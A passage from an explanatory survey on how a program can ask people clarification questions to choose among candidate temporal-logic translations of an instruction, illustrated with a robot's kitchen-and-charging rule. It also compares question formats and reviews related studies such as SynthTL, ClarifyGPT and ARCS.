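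*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models* (Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, 2024) criticises nl2spec for leaving that assembly to the model. Its tool, SynthTL, arranges the phrases in a tree. A parent sentence has placeholders for some of its phrases, and each of those phrases gets its own branch. A person accepts or rejects every breakdown and every small formula, and the tool then combines the accepted formulas mechanically. For the kitchen instruction, the tree might look like this.

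| Phrase | Possible formulas |
|---|---|
| "A until B" | A U B, A W B |
| A: "Don't enter the kitchen" | ¬k |
| B: "you have charged" | c, c ∧ F k, c ∧ ¬k |

The difference between φ1 and φ2 is now in the first row, so the program could ask, "You said 'until you have charged'. Does the robot have to charge in any case?" A person checking the last row would probably strike out c ∧ F k, because "you have charged" doesn't refer to a later visit to the kitchen.

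The rows combine into six formulas. Four are equivalent to φ1, φ2, φ3 and φ4, and a fifth, ¬k W (c ∧ F k), is another version of φ2. The sixth, ¬k W (c ∧ ¬k), matches none of the translator's four candidates. It lets the robot skip charging if it never enters the kitchen, but requires it to charge outside before entering. This is a sensible requirement. One of the experts in Cosler and colleagues' study wrote a formula of the same form for "If b holds at some point, a has to hold somewhere beforehand."

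With the original list, a person who wants this rule says that charging is optional. That answer leaves only φ2, so the program stops before asking where the charger may be. The program would settle each phrase separately if it used the tree, and could reach the right combination.

The saving in effort is much larger for long texts, because each additional phrase adds only its own options to the total but multiplies the number of complete formulas. Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel translated three specifications of a hardware communication protocol, averaging 449 words. For one of them, which had about 7 × 10¹⁶ candidate formulas, the human validator checked 96 sub-translations and corrected 18 formulas and 11 breakdowns. On average, a corrected formula was 3% of the size of the full one.

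SynthTL also has help that a household robot lacks. After the person approves the tree, a model checker tests the complete formula against an existing hardware design and identifies phrases that may have caused a failure. The person validating the tree must also be able to read small pieces of LTL. For people who can't, the phrase is useful mainly because the question can quote it.

### A trace in words

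The program has to describe {} by what doesn't happen. "The robot did nothing" could mean it was switched off, while "the robot neither charged nor entered the kitchen all day" covers both facts the formulas use.

A description usually fits many traces, and a candidate may accept some of them and reject others. This matters for {c,k}, the trace that separates φ4 from the other three, but not for {}, because any number of empty steps gives the same verdicts.

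| Description of {c,k} | Another trace that fits | Does φ4 accept that trace? |
|---|---|---|
| "The robot charges and is in the kitchen." | {c}; {k} | Yes |
| "The robot charges while it is in the kitchen." | {c}; {c,k} | Yes |
| "Before charging at all, the robot goes into the kitchen for the first time and starts charging at once." | {}; {c,k} | No |

The first two describe {c,k} accurately but are bad questions. A person who means φ4 might imagine the robot charging in the hall first and say yes, and the program would then remove φ4. The third works because φ4 rejects every trace that fits it, while the other candidates accept all of those traces.

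Amazon sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which translates text into logic and compares it with a written policy. If the translation models disagree, the tool returns a finding that the text is ambiguous. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, the finding includes up to two competing interpretations and up to two "difference scenarios", which assign values to the variables to show how the interpretations differ. The technical reference, AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, confirms the limit of two scenarios.

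Amazon's tool does not ask the user a question. According to its documentation, the user should compare the interpretations, find the source of the disagreement and fix it. One source it describes is overlapping variables, where the models use different variables for the same concept. In the kitchen example, one translation might use "charging" and another "battery full". The four candidates all use c, so comparing them could not reveal this problem. If one of them used "battery full", a day on which the robot docks for a minute would reveal the difference.

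### Questions written by a language model

A language model can replace these stiff descriptions with something a person might actually say. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, tried this for computer programs. A request such as "write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify ascending or descending order, so a model may write programs that behave differently. ClarifyGPT uses this disagreement in four steps:

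1. The model writes several programs for the request and some test inputs, and a simple routine changes those inputs to make many more.
2. ClarifyGPT runs every program on every input. If the outputs all match, it asks nothing and returns one of the programs.
3. Otherwise it groups the programs by their outputs and gives the model one from each group. The model first analyses why they differ and then writes questions.
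4. ClarifyGPT adds the questions and answers to the original request, and the model writes a new program.

On a benchmark of 427 small programming tasks, this procedure flagged 140 requests as ambiguous and produced an average of 2.85 questions for each, or roughly 400 questions for one person to answer. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered them, three people per task. GPT-4's success rate rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, or about 42 more tasks solved. On a stricter version of the benchmark with over 100 extra tests per task, the rate rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

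The people answering hadn't written the requests, so Mu and colleagues gave them the benchmark's unit tests, which list inputs and expected outputs. The researchers then used the same tests to grade the new programs on the original benchmark. Someone who reads an expected output can pass on details that a real user might not think to mention. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because scores also rose on the stricter version of the benchmark, which has extra tests the participants hadn't seen.

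A separate question is whether showing the model the differing programs helps. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every request without comparing programs, scored 73.77% on the original benchmark. Its score is the same in the experiment with people and in the one where a language model simulated the answers, so it probably had simulated answers in both. The fairer comparison is therefore with ClarifyGPT's 78.69% with simulated answers, a gap of about five points rather than seven. Some of that gap may come from ClarifyGPT not asking questions about clear requests.

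Imprecise questions are also less of a problem for ClarifyGPT than for the kitchen program. ClarifyGPT's model reads the conversation and writes a new program instead of using the answer to remove candidates, so an answer can be useful even if it has little to do with the original disagreement. The kitchen program removes formulas based on a yes or no answer. If the model asks "Should the robot charge before it goes into the kitchen?", almost anyone who gave the instruction will say yes, and that answer doesn't justify removing any formula.

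Similar methods exist for signal temporal logic. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes DialogueSTL, which chooses a formula using a grammar-based parser, language models, clarifications from the user and a few demonstrations. A robot then learns to satisfy the formula by trial and error. The paper reports high accuracy after a few demonstrations and a few exchanges with an "oracle" user, who gives the correct answer, so this result doesn't show whether the wording of the questions would confuse a person. *ClarifySTL* (2026) presents an interactive language-model agent that clarifies requirements as part of translating them into the same logic.

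### Questions about the kind of mismatch

The program can ask what sort of thing is wrong instead of asking about a particular difference. Roy and Huang do this at two levels. At Level 1, the program asks about a type of mismatch, and the teacher answers yes, no or unsure. If the answer is yes, the program asks for the requirement itself at Level 2. The table shows both levels applied to {} and a person who means φ1.

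| Type | Level 1 question | Likely answer for {} | Level 2 asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired behaviour | Does anything happen that should not happen? | No | Which event, and when? |
| Missing behaviour | Is something required missing? | Yes | What is missing, and when is it required? |
| Ordering | Do any events happen in the wrong order? | No | Which events, and in what order? |
| Completion | Is any task left unfinished? | Perhaps | Which task, and what would complete it? |
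| Repetition | Does anything happen too often or not often enough? | Perhaps | Which event, and how should that change? |

At Level 2 the person might say "It should have charged", which translates to F c and rules out φ2. Someone who means φ3 might say that it should have charged and gone into the kitchen, which rules out φ1, φ2 and φ4 at once. An open question can therefore rule out more formulas than a yes/no question. But a program has to translate the answer, and a person who replies "It has to charge before it goes into the kitchen" has given another ambiguous instruction. Roy and Huang assume that the translation is correct and do not test it.

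Their learner can use the answers for ranking, which changes the order in which it compares formulas, or for pruning, which limits the search to formulas that fit the answer. It widens a pruned search only if no formula in it agrees with the labels the learner has collected. The next table shows the results for pruning when the learner compared all rival formulas.

| Answers used for pruning | Labelled traces without them | With correct answers | Runs that succeeded with wrong answers |
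|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, arbitrary traces | 16.2 | 14.6 | 74 of 100 |
| Level 1, environments | 12.5 | 10.5 | 43 of 80 |
| Level 2, arbitrary traces | 16.0 | 14.1 | 58 of 100 |
| Level 2, environments | 13.7 | 11.9 | not reported |

The largest saving is 16%, or only two traces, for Level 1 in the environments, and this count leaves out the Level 1 questions themselves. If a person has to answer five of those questions to avoid judging two behaviours, the session gets longer. For arbitrary traces, some savings were larger than the averages suggest, because only half of the targets matched any of the five question types. If nothing changed for the other half, the saving for the targets that matched was about three traces.

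Wrong answers hurt far more than correct answers helped. The experiment chose wrong Level 2 answers that were as close to correct as possible, which probably makes them more harmful. A large mistake soon contradicts the labels and forces the search to widen, but a small one may never do so. Some failures would not matter in practice, though. In one example, the correct formula was G F a and the "wrong" answer was F a, which is wrong only for the empty trace.

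Level 1 has a further problem that does not show up in the simulation. A simulated answer counts as correct if the target formula has one of the shapes listed for that type, and the shape of φ1, one condition until another, is listed under ordering. But a person who looks at {} will sensibly say that something is missing and that nothing happened in the wrong order. Pruning would then start with formulas such as F c and leave out φ1. Unless some label contradicted every formula of those shapes, the learner could settle on F c even though the person had answered both questions correctly, and F c lets the robot go into the kitchen before it charges.

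With ranking, every run succeeded even when the answers were wrong, but correct answers barely reduced the number of labels (from 16.2 to 16.0 on arbitrary traces). The kitchen program has only four candidates and doesn't need to prune them on such vague evidence. If the person says that something is missing, the program can ask "Must the robot charge at some point?" and remove candidates only after that answer.

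### Checking a question before asking it

A faithful question is one whose answers, read literally, rule out exactly the candidates that the program then removes. The program can test for this by reversing the translation, much as Duan and colleagues' program parses its own paraphrases:

1. A translator receives the question, without the candidates or the trace, and turns what a "yes" would claim into a formula ψ.
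2. The program works out how a person who meant each candidate would answer.
3. It compares the result with the split it intended. If the two differ, or if all the candidates predict the same answer, it discards the question.

Step 2 depends on the form of the question. In the table, φ is the candidate.

| Form of question | φ predicts "yes" if | φ predicts "no" if |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you mean that ...?" | ψ and φ are equivalent | they are not |
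| "Must ...?" | no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ | some trace does |
| "Suppose ... Is that all right?" | no trace satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ | no trace satisfies ψ ∧ φ |

In the last row, ψ has to fit at least one trace. If φ accepts some of the traces that fit ψ and rejects others, φ predicts neither answer and the description is too loose, like the first two descriptions of {c,k} above.

The question "Must the robot charge at some point?" gives ψ = F c. Candidate φ2 accepts {}, which violates F c, so it predicts the answer "no". The other three candidates predict "yes", and the question passes.

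The distinguishing traces that the program already has can be used to reject bad questions quickly, but a question that passes this test still needs the full search. For example, "Must the robot charge straight away?" gives ψ = c. Among the stored traces {}, {c} and {c,k}, only {} has no charge at the first step, and only φ2 accepts it, so the question seems to split the candidates in the same way as the last one. In fact, no candidate requires an immediate charge, since they all accept {}; {c}; {k}. A person who means φ1 would therefore answer no, and the program would remove φ1.

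The question "Must the robot stay out of the kitchen until it has charged?" only repeats the instruction, so the translator can read it in the same four ways.

| Translator's reading of the question | Candidates that predict "yes" | Candidates that predict "no" |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | φ1, φ3, φ4 | φ2 |
| φ2 | all | none |
| φ3 | φ3 | φ1, φ2, φ4 |
| φ4 | φ4 | φ1, φ2, φ3 |

The person will say yes whichever candidate they mean, because they have just given that instruction. If the translator returns φ2, the check correctly discards the question. If it returns φ1, the question seems to separate φ2 from the rest and passes, and the yes then removes φ2 for no reason. If it returns φ3, a yes would leave only the formula that forces the robot into the kitchen.

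The program should therefore translate each question several times, the same way it obtained the original candidates, and discard a question if its translations lead to different splits. That won't catch a model that always turns "until" into U. A second rule from Duan and colleagues helps here by excluding questions that reuse the ambiguous words in their original arrangement. A phrase-by-phrase translation like SynthTL's can identify those words. Here they are "until you have charged", so the question fails that rule.

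The check is only as reliable as the translator, and evidence on the translator's accuracy is mixed. The 44.4% in Cosler and colleagues' study comes from a 2022 model tested on deliberately difficult sentences. NeuroSTAR, using models from 2026, was almost always right on two benchmarks after the researchers dealt with the ambiguous sentences. Both results are for complete requirements. A question like "Must the robot charge at some point?" needs only one operator and should be easier to translate, but neither study measured accuracy on such questions.

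*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a model that treated "unless" in a requirement as simple negation, when it meant that something should hold until a condition occurred. Suppose the program back-translates φ2 as "The robot stays out of the kitchen unless it has charged". A translator that made the same mistake would return G(¬c → ¬k), which allows the robot in the kitchen only while it is charging and so rejects {c}; {k}. The check would then discard a good sentence because this formula isn't equivalent to φ2.

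If the check rejects a good question, the question only has to be reworded. Passing a bad question is much worse, because the person's sincere answer may rule out the formula they want. It therefore makes sense to make the check strict and to run it with a different model from the one that wrote the question, since a model may read its own question as intended and miss an error in the wording.

Strictness has one drawback. "Must the robot charge again before every visit?" fails the check because the answer is no under all four candidates. But a person who wants the robot to recharge each time would say yes, which would show that none of the candidates is right. Questions that split the list won't reveal this, so it may be worth keeping one question like this for the end, when a single candidate is left.

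## When to show and when to tell

A program that has found a difference between two candidates can usually either show the person a behaviour, such as {}, or ask a general question, such as "Must the robot charge at some point?" Both separate φ2 from the other three kitchen candidates. A verdict on {} concerns only that behaviour, and the program draws the general conclusion by removing candidates. An answer to the general question covers every day on which the robot doesn't charge, but this only helps if the person understood the question the way the program did.

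### Four differences, each asked both ways

In the last row, s means that the smoke alarm is sounding and p that the power is out.

| What the candidates disagree about | Trace to show | Sentence to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Whether charging has a deadline | {}; {}; {}; {}; {c} | "Is there a time by which the robot must have charged?" |
| Whether the robot must charge on a day without a kitchen visit (φ1, φ2) | {} | "If nothing needs doing in the kitchen, must the robot still charge?" |
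| Whether the robot may be in the kitchen at the charging step, or only from the next step on (φ1, φ4) | {c,k} | "May the robot be in the kitchen when it starts charging?" |
| Whether an alarm during a power cut lets the robot in uncharged | {s,p,k} | "If the smoke alarm goes off during a power cut, may the robot go in without charging?" |

**An obligation with no deadline.** φ1 requires the robot to charge eventually, however late. Each possible deadline, such as noon, needs its own formula. Accepting the trace in the table rules out deadlines of four steps or fewer, but not longer ones. Any finite trace leaves some longer deadlines possible, so no number of accepted traces can establish that there is no deadline. If the longest deadline on the list is eight steps, a trace in which the robot first charges at step 9 does separate φ1 from the rest. But the person may have meant a deadline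 of twelve steps, which the program wouldn't detect. Words are better here because a single question can cover all deadlines.

φ2 requires the robot to have charged by the time it enters the kitchen, if it enters at all. In {} the robot never enters, so it complies with φ2 whether or not it has charged. A person looking at this picture has little to judge and may say yes simply because nothing bad happened. The sentence states the condition that the picture lacks, so words are better again.

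Showing a trace works well when the candidates differ over what must happen after the trigger, as long as the trace includes the trigger. For example, a rule about second visits needs a trace such as {c}; {k}; {}; {k}. A search for distinguishing traces also returns traces of this kind.

When candidate formulas differ by one time step, ordinary phrases such as "once it has charged" don't settle whether two things may happen at the same step. The same problem arises in ARTEMIS with "immediately pullup" and "at next point pullup", which many readers would take to mean the same thing. The sentence in the table is also too loose. It fits the trace {k}; {c,k}, in which the robot enters the kitchen a step before it charges, but φ1 rejects that trace.

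Showing is better here because rows of states show the difference exactly, but a simulation may not work. A robot has to cross the floor to reach a charger on the far wall, so if the program records a step every second, the simulation shows the robot in the kitchen before it charges, and all four candidates reject that.

Suppose the translator returns ¬k W (c ∨ s), which lets the robot in once it has charged or the alarm has sounded, and ¬k W (c ∨ (s ∧ ¬p)), which makes the exception for the alarm only while the power is on. The two formulas can disagree only if the alarm sounds during a power cut. If the alarm and the power cut each occur at one step in a thousand, independently, they coincide at one step in a million, so watching the robot is unlikely to reveal the difference. The search for a distinguishing trace ignores how likely events are, so it finds {s,p,k} as easily as any other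 one-step trace.

Once the program has the trace, either kind of question can work. Words are probably safer, because the sentence names both events, while someone watching a simulation may hear the alarm and miss the power cut. But the program has to build the sentence from the trace. "May the robot go in uncharged in an emergency?" sounds more natural, but a person who wants no exception during a power cut could easily say yes to it.

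### Studies of robots that ask questions

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds of question. In a "label query", the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right, which is a demonstration question. In a "feature query", the robot asks whether some aspect of the task matters, which is close to a verbal question. A "demonstration query" differs from a demonstration question because the robot asks the person to perform the task.

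In the first experiment, 12 people learned four tasks from videos and could ask the experimenter anything. They asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were about features, 14% asked for a verdict on an action and 4% asked for a demonstration.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. The robot asked two scripted questions about each skill, and the participants then ranked the three kinds of question.

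| Kind of question | Ranked smartest by | Ranked easiest by | Average time to ask | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a behaviour | 3 | 10 | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Say whether a feature matters | 13 | 5 | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |
| Perform the task | 2 | 3 | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the one for ease was not. Showing a behaviour took longer than asking about a feature, but people answered faster, so both took about 17 seconds in total. Some of the slow answers came from non-native English speakers who hadn't understood the feature question and needed to hear it again. Excluding these people, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. The robot asked only one kind of question about each skill, so some of the differences may come from the skills rather than the question types.

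Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, ran a larger study with 144 people online. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. Everyone tried four ways of teaching: giving an example, judging one as good or bad, choosing the better of two, and marking the decisive part of one. In both groups, marking took the longest, and people rated it the most effortful and frustrating. With the lander, choosing between two videos took longer than judging one and left people less confident. So PICK's pairs may demand more effort than single behaviours, even if they make a difference easier to notice.

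These tasks resemble clarification questions in that a person with a goal in mind gives a short answer about a robot's behaviour. But neither study measured how often people answered correctly, which is what matters most when an answer removes candidates. The skills taught to the humanoid robot also involved angles and heights, which are easy to show and hard to name, whereas "must charge at some point" is easy to say and hard to show.

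*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) comes closer to temporal logic. Its tool lets users build a query from menus, translates the query into LTLf, and finds matching video clips of a simulated car. Forty people without training in logic matched clips to queries, descriptions to queries, and queries to descriptions. Each question had four options, and about 90% of participants were right on four of the six questions.

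Two misunderstandings caused roughly 90% of the errors. People confused being behind a car with being in front of one, and they misread or ignored the conditions on what happens between the start and the end of a clip. The second error is relevant to the kitchen rule, because "until" is such a condition. However, participants were asked to find the query that matched a clip or a text, not to say what they wanted the car to do.

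None of these studies compared how people respond to the same difference between temporal formulas when it is shown as a picture and when it is described in a sentence. The choice between showing and telling therefore has to rest on indirect evidence and on the arguments for each.

### The argument for showing

The argument for showing cases assumes that people judge them better than abstractions. The logic surveys partly support this, but their participants compared traces with formulas, not with their own wishes. Cakmak and Thomaz's participants most often ranked judging a behaviour as the easiest kind of question, but people can still answer an easy question wrongly. The program also deliberately picks unusual cases, such as a day on which the robot does nothing, and a person may never have formed an opinion about them.

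The next premise, that a trace has one meaning, is true for the program, since each candidate formula either accepts the trace or rejects it. But the person may react to incidental details of the picture or wonder why the robot is showing it. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) points out that people may find a robot's most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. Someone shown a trace in which the robot stands idle all day might conclude that it has misunderstood the whole instruction, and answer no for that reason.

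Finally, the argument assumes that the program knows what to conclude from the answer, but a no doesn't show which part of the trace was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest performing a task in pieces and asking after each whether it is right so far. That helps to locate a mistake in a movement, but for a temporal formula it changes the question to whether the formula can still be satisfied. A robot that has done nothing yet can still comply with all four kitchen rules. After {c,k}, φ4 is the only one that can no longer be satisfied. Asking "Is this right so far?" can therefore separate φ4 from the others, but it can never separate φ1, φ2 and φ3 from one another, because they forbid exactly the same beginnings. To tell those three apart, the program has to show a complete day.

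### The argument for words

The main premise is that sentences generalise, and the deadline case shows how much that can save. But people may agree to a general statement without thinking of the exceptions, as with the emergency question. Sometimes a general question also has no true yes-or-no answer. One of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants couldn't say whether the robot might pour soda from different heights, because it depended.

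The other premise is that words convey reasons. A no to {} doesn't explain what is wrong with it, while a yes to "Must the robot charge at some point?" identifies one requirement. There is some recent evidence that naming the point at issue helps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that looks for features that vary a lot between a person's demonstrations, such as how far the robot arm stays from a laptop. This variation could mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop or that they weren't paying attention to it, so the system says that it is uncertain about the distance and asks for more demonstrations.

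In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation of what was unclear than after no guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour. This suggests that telling people can work better than letting them find out by watching. But the participants only demonstrated the task, so the study doesn't show that an explanation would help them judge a behaviour or answer a yes/no question more accurately.

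A program can also name only the reasons it can represent. If a person dislikes {} because the robot blocks the hall all day, no question built from k and c will mention that reason.

### Letting the program choose

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot learner that chooses both the kind of question and its content. For each kind, it finds the question with the highest expected information gain and divides that gain by the logarithm of the cost assigned to that kind. The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a choice between two behaviours and 5 for a yes/no verdict. With these costs, the learner asked for more yes/no verdicts than without them. A simulated teacher gave all the answers, and none of the questions were verbal.

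This method gives no basis for choosing between {} and "Must the robot charge at some point?" Both split the candidates in the same way, so they have the same expected gain. If Cakmak and Thomaz's times are a guide, they also take about equally long. They could still differ in how often people answer them correctly, but Fitzgerald and colleagues assume the same reliability for every kind of question.

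Raising the share of correct answers from the assumed 85% to 95% increases the question's expected gain from the 0.38 bits calculated earlier to 0.69 bits. A wording or picture that prevents two thirds of the mistakes therefore nearly doubles the expected gain, a larger improvement than choosing a different trace could give here.

### Showing and telling together

The program can show and tell in the same question. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, people accompanied 59% of their feature questions with a gesture or an action, such as holding up a green circle while asking whether the top one had to be green. Some tried several grasps when they asked whether it mattered how they grasped a block.

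**A captioned trace** does the same for the kitchen rule. "The robot charges while it is in the kitchen" is too loose to describe {c,k} on its own, but it works as a caption under a picture of {c,k}, because the picture shows the exact trace and the caption only has to point out what matters. Several pictures can also share one caption. For the deadline, the program could show the robot charging in the morning, at noon and at night, and ask "Does it matter when?"

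Two traces that differ in one fact show the difference without naming it. The traces `{}; {c}` and `{}; {c,k}` differ only in whether the robot is in the kitchen when it charges. A person who accepts only the first means φ4, one who accepts only the second means φ3, and one who accepts both means φ1 or φ2.

**A marked trace** highlights the deciding facts. In Koppol and colleagues' study, people found marking the hardest of the four tasks, which is a good reason to have the program do it.

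#### How a program finds the decisive facts

Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, give a method for finding these facts. They treat a trace as a set of observations, each recording whether one fact is true at one step. The program can lock an observation, which keeps it as it is, or unlock it, which lets it change. There are two kinds of explanation:

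- An abductive explanation is a set of observations that guarantees the verdict when locked, whatever happens to the rest.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of observations that makes the opposite verdict possible when unlocked, while the rest stay as they are.

Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside them would do. These are the explanations for why φ3 rejects {}; {c}:

| Explanation | Observations |
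|---|---|
| Abductive | Not in the kitchen at step 1, not in the kitchen at step 2 |
| Abductive | Not charging at step 1, not in the kitchen at step 2 |
| Contrastive | Not in the kitchen at step 2 |
| Contrastive | Not charging at step 1, not in the kitchen at step 1 |

Every abductive explanation shares at least one observation with every contrastive one. If it didn't, the program could change the verdict without altering any locked observation, so locking those observations would not guarantee the verdict.

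Both abductive explanations are correct, but only the first would make sense to most people, since it means that the robot never visits the kitchen. The second is true because the robot would have to charge at step 2 or later, which is too late for a visit. A program that marked those two cells would probably confuse people.

Fionda and colleagues explain why a single formula accepts or rejects a trace. A clarification question concerns a disagreement between two formulas, so the program can apply the same method to φ1 ∧ ¬φ3, which is true exactly when φ1 accepts a trace and φ3 rejects it. For the trace {}; {c}, the only abductive explanation is that the robot charges at step 2 and isn't in the kitchen at either step. The program would mark those three observations and leave "not charging at step 1" unmarked. It can also use the contrastive explanations to find traces to pair with this one.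 For example, changing "not in the kitchen at step 2" gives {}; {c,k}, which both formulas accept.

To find one abductive explanation, the program can start with every observation locked and unlock them one at a time. After each unlocking, it checks whether any trace that agrees with the remaining locks gets the opposite verdict. If one does, it locks that observation again. This takes one check per observation. Deciding whether a set of locks guarantees a verdict is coNP-complete, so a check can be slow in the worst case.

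Fionda and colleagues' program, which uses a logic solver to list explanations of both kinds, ran on 3,422 problems built from six logs of real processes. It found a first abductive explanation in 0.09 seconds on average and a first contrastive one in about a second. It listed all the explanations within 10 seconds of computing time for about 30% of the problems. For those problems, the median abductive explanation had 4 to 6 observations, depending on the log, and the median contrastive one had 12 to 20. So with complicated rules, a marked trace may stay readable when a pair would differ in a dozen facts or more. But the median number of abductive explanations per problem ranged from 12 to 177, so the program needs a way to pick one that people will understand. The study didn't test the explanations on people.

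The method also keeps the length of the trace fixed, which can make a correct explanation misleading. Fionda and colleagues' delivery robot must charge at the step after its battery runs low. In one trace the battery is low at the last step, and that observation alone guarantees a violation because there is no next step. If the program marks only "battery low", a person may think the robot was wrong to run low, when the trace ended before it could charge. The program should also mark the end of the trace.

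## Yes/no questions, multiple choice, and the answers "none" and "unsure"

The program also has to decide which answers to offer, because a question can't split the candidates into more groups than it has answers. The program has five main formats to choose from.

| Format | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no on one behaviour | "The robot neither charges nor enters the kitchen all day. Is that all right?" | 2 |
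| Choice between two behaviours | "Which is all right, charging in the hall or charging in the kitchen?" | 2, or 4 with "both" and "neither" |
| One of k | "Which of these k rules did you mean?" | k, or k + 1 with "none of these" |
| Tick all that apply | "Tick each of these m days that would be all right." | 2ᵐ |
| Open question | "What did you want to happen about charging?" | No fixed number |

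With b possible answers per question, t questions can distinguish at most bᵗ candidates. Four candidates therefore require at least two yes/no questions, but one question with four possible answers may be enough. An open question has no such limit, but the program has to translate the answer.

Danas and colleagues describe several earlier robots that asked for clarification. Whitney and colleagues' robot asked about each object the person might want in turn, which amounts to a series of yes/no questions. Lignos and colleagues' robot pointed out which part of a command the person had to restate, which is closer to an open question. Deits, Tellex and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying Commands with Information-Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, used information theory to clarify ambiguities in the command itself. Danas and colleagues see that work as complementary to their own, which clarifies differences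 between formulas.

Finding out which of ten objects a person wants can take nine yes/no questions, or one multiple-choice question that lists all ten. Multiple choice works in this case because the person wants exactly one of the objects.

### One intended rule, several acceptable behaviours

A menu of rules works for the same reason. Once the program has removed equivalent candidates, the question "Which rule did you mean?" has at most one right answer, whereas "Which behaviour is acceptable?" can have several, as with the menu of trajectories described earlier.

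Suppose the program shows the three distinguishing traces {}, {c} and {c,k}, lets the person choose one, and treats the other two as unacceptable. A person who means φ1 gets φ4 if they pick {c} and φ3 if they pick {c,k}, so they can't get φ1.

The program could instead conclude only that the chosen behaviour is acceptable. That avoids the error, but {c} then removes only φ3, and the program has to keep asking. A choice between two behaviours has the same problem unless the person can also answer "both" or "neither".

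### Three turns or one

With yes/no questions, the program can ask about {}, then {c,k}, then {c}, and stop when one candidate is left. A person who means φ1 or φ3 needs three turns. The program can get the same information in one turn with a form that lists the three days and asks which are all right. The eight possible sets of answers are:

| Idle: {} | Charges, no kitchen visit: {c} | Charges in the kitchen: {c,k} | Result |
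|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | φ1 |
| yes | yes | yes | φ2 |
| no | no | yes | φ3 |
| no | yes | no | φ4 |
| yes | yes | no | No candidate fits |
| no | no | no | No candidate fits |
| yes | no | yes | No candidate fits |
| yes | no | no | No candidate fits |

The last four rows mean that either the intended formula is missing from the list or the person made a mistake. Yes-yes-no fits ¬k W (c ∧ ¬k), the rule from the phrase table that combines φ2's optional charging with φ4's condition on where the robot charges. Three noes could come from a person who wants the robot to charge outside the kitchen and then visit the kitchen, which is ¬k U (c ∧ ¬k ∧ F k). The other two patterns would fit a person who wants the robot to charge only when it is going to the kitchen. People are less likely to want that, so the program should first check for a mistake.

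A single mistake can't produce yes-no-no, because that pattern differs from every candidate's answers in at least two places. Each of the other three patterns is one changed answer away from two candidates. For example, someone who means φ3 or φ4 could answer no three times by making one mistake. The program can show {c}; {k}, which all four candidates accept. If the person accepts it and confirms the three noes, they probably want both a visit and a charge outside the kitchen.

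Asking the questions one at a time would not reveal any of this, because each question concerns a trace on which the remaining candidates disagree. Every answer is therefore consistent with at least one candidate, and the list never becomes empty. In the order above, three "no" answers would lead to φ4, and the other three unmatched patterns would lead to φ2.

The form always takes three judgements. Asking one question at a time takes 1.9 on average, using the translator's probabilities from earlier. The form therefore needs about one more judgement, but it takes fewer turns and can reveal that the intended formula is missing from the list. It does not always reveal this, because a person who wants the robot to charge at least once every day, and again before each visit, answers no-yes-yes just like someone who means φ1.

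An unticked box is also ambiguous, since the person may have rejected the behaviour or overlooked it. Yes and no buttons in each row avoid this ambiguity.

Multiple choice works less well for long lists. The eight deadline candidates from earlier would need seven rows, one for each step from 2 to 8 at which the robot might first charge, whereas three well-chosen yes/no questions would be enough.

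### Multiple choice in text-to-SQL tools

Text-to-SQL programs translate questions in ordinary language into database queries, and several of them now ask multiple-choice questions. Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARCS*, compared three formats on 311 tasks, using the language model o4-mini to ask the questions:

- In free conversation, the model asked about one ambiguity at a time and the user replied in words.
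- With a list of complete readings, the user chose one full rewording of the question.
- With multiple choice for each phrase, the user answered a separate question about each ambiguous phrase and set a slider for vague amounts such as "high".

The table shows how often the final query gave the intended result.

| Format | Correct result | User effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, at most 1 question | 31.51% | 20 |
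| Conversation, at most 3 questions | 39.55% | 27 |
| Conversation, at most 5 questions | 39.87% | 31 |
| Conversation, no limit | 43.73% | 34 |
| List of complete readings | 28.94% | 39 |
| Multiple choice for each phrase | 42.44% | 18 |

Multiple choice for each phrase was about as accurate as unlimited conversation (132 tasks against 136) and took roughly half the effort. The list of complete readings did about as well as the other formats when a question had one ambiguous phrase, but much worse when it had several. For example, one task is to find "the total revenue for each nation in 1995". Revenue could be before or after discounts and with or without returned items, the nation could be the customer's or the supplier's, and at least four dates could count. A list would have to include at least 32 complete readings, whereas asking about each choice separately takes only four short questions.

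The kitchen instruction has far fewer readings, so a complete list is still possible, but the question can also be split into parts. The three rows of the form above ask separately about charging, visiting and the place of charging, so the person doesn't have to compare four long sentences.

The effort figures apply less well to real users. The user was simulated by a language model that was given the intended meaning of every phrase. Hu and colleagues measured effort as the number of tokens (pieces of text) the simulated user wrote, plus a tenth of those it read. Ticking an option takes few tokens however hard the decision is, and a simulated user that already has the answer doesn't show how often people misread the options.

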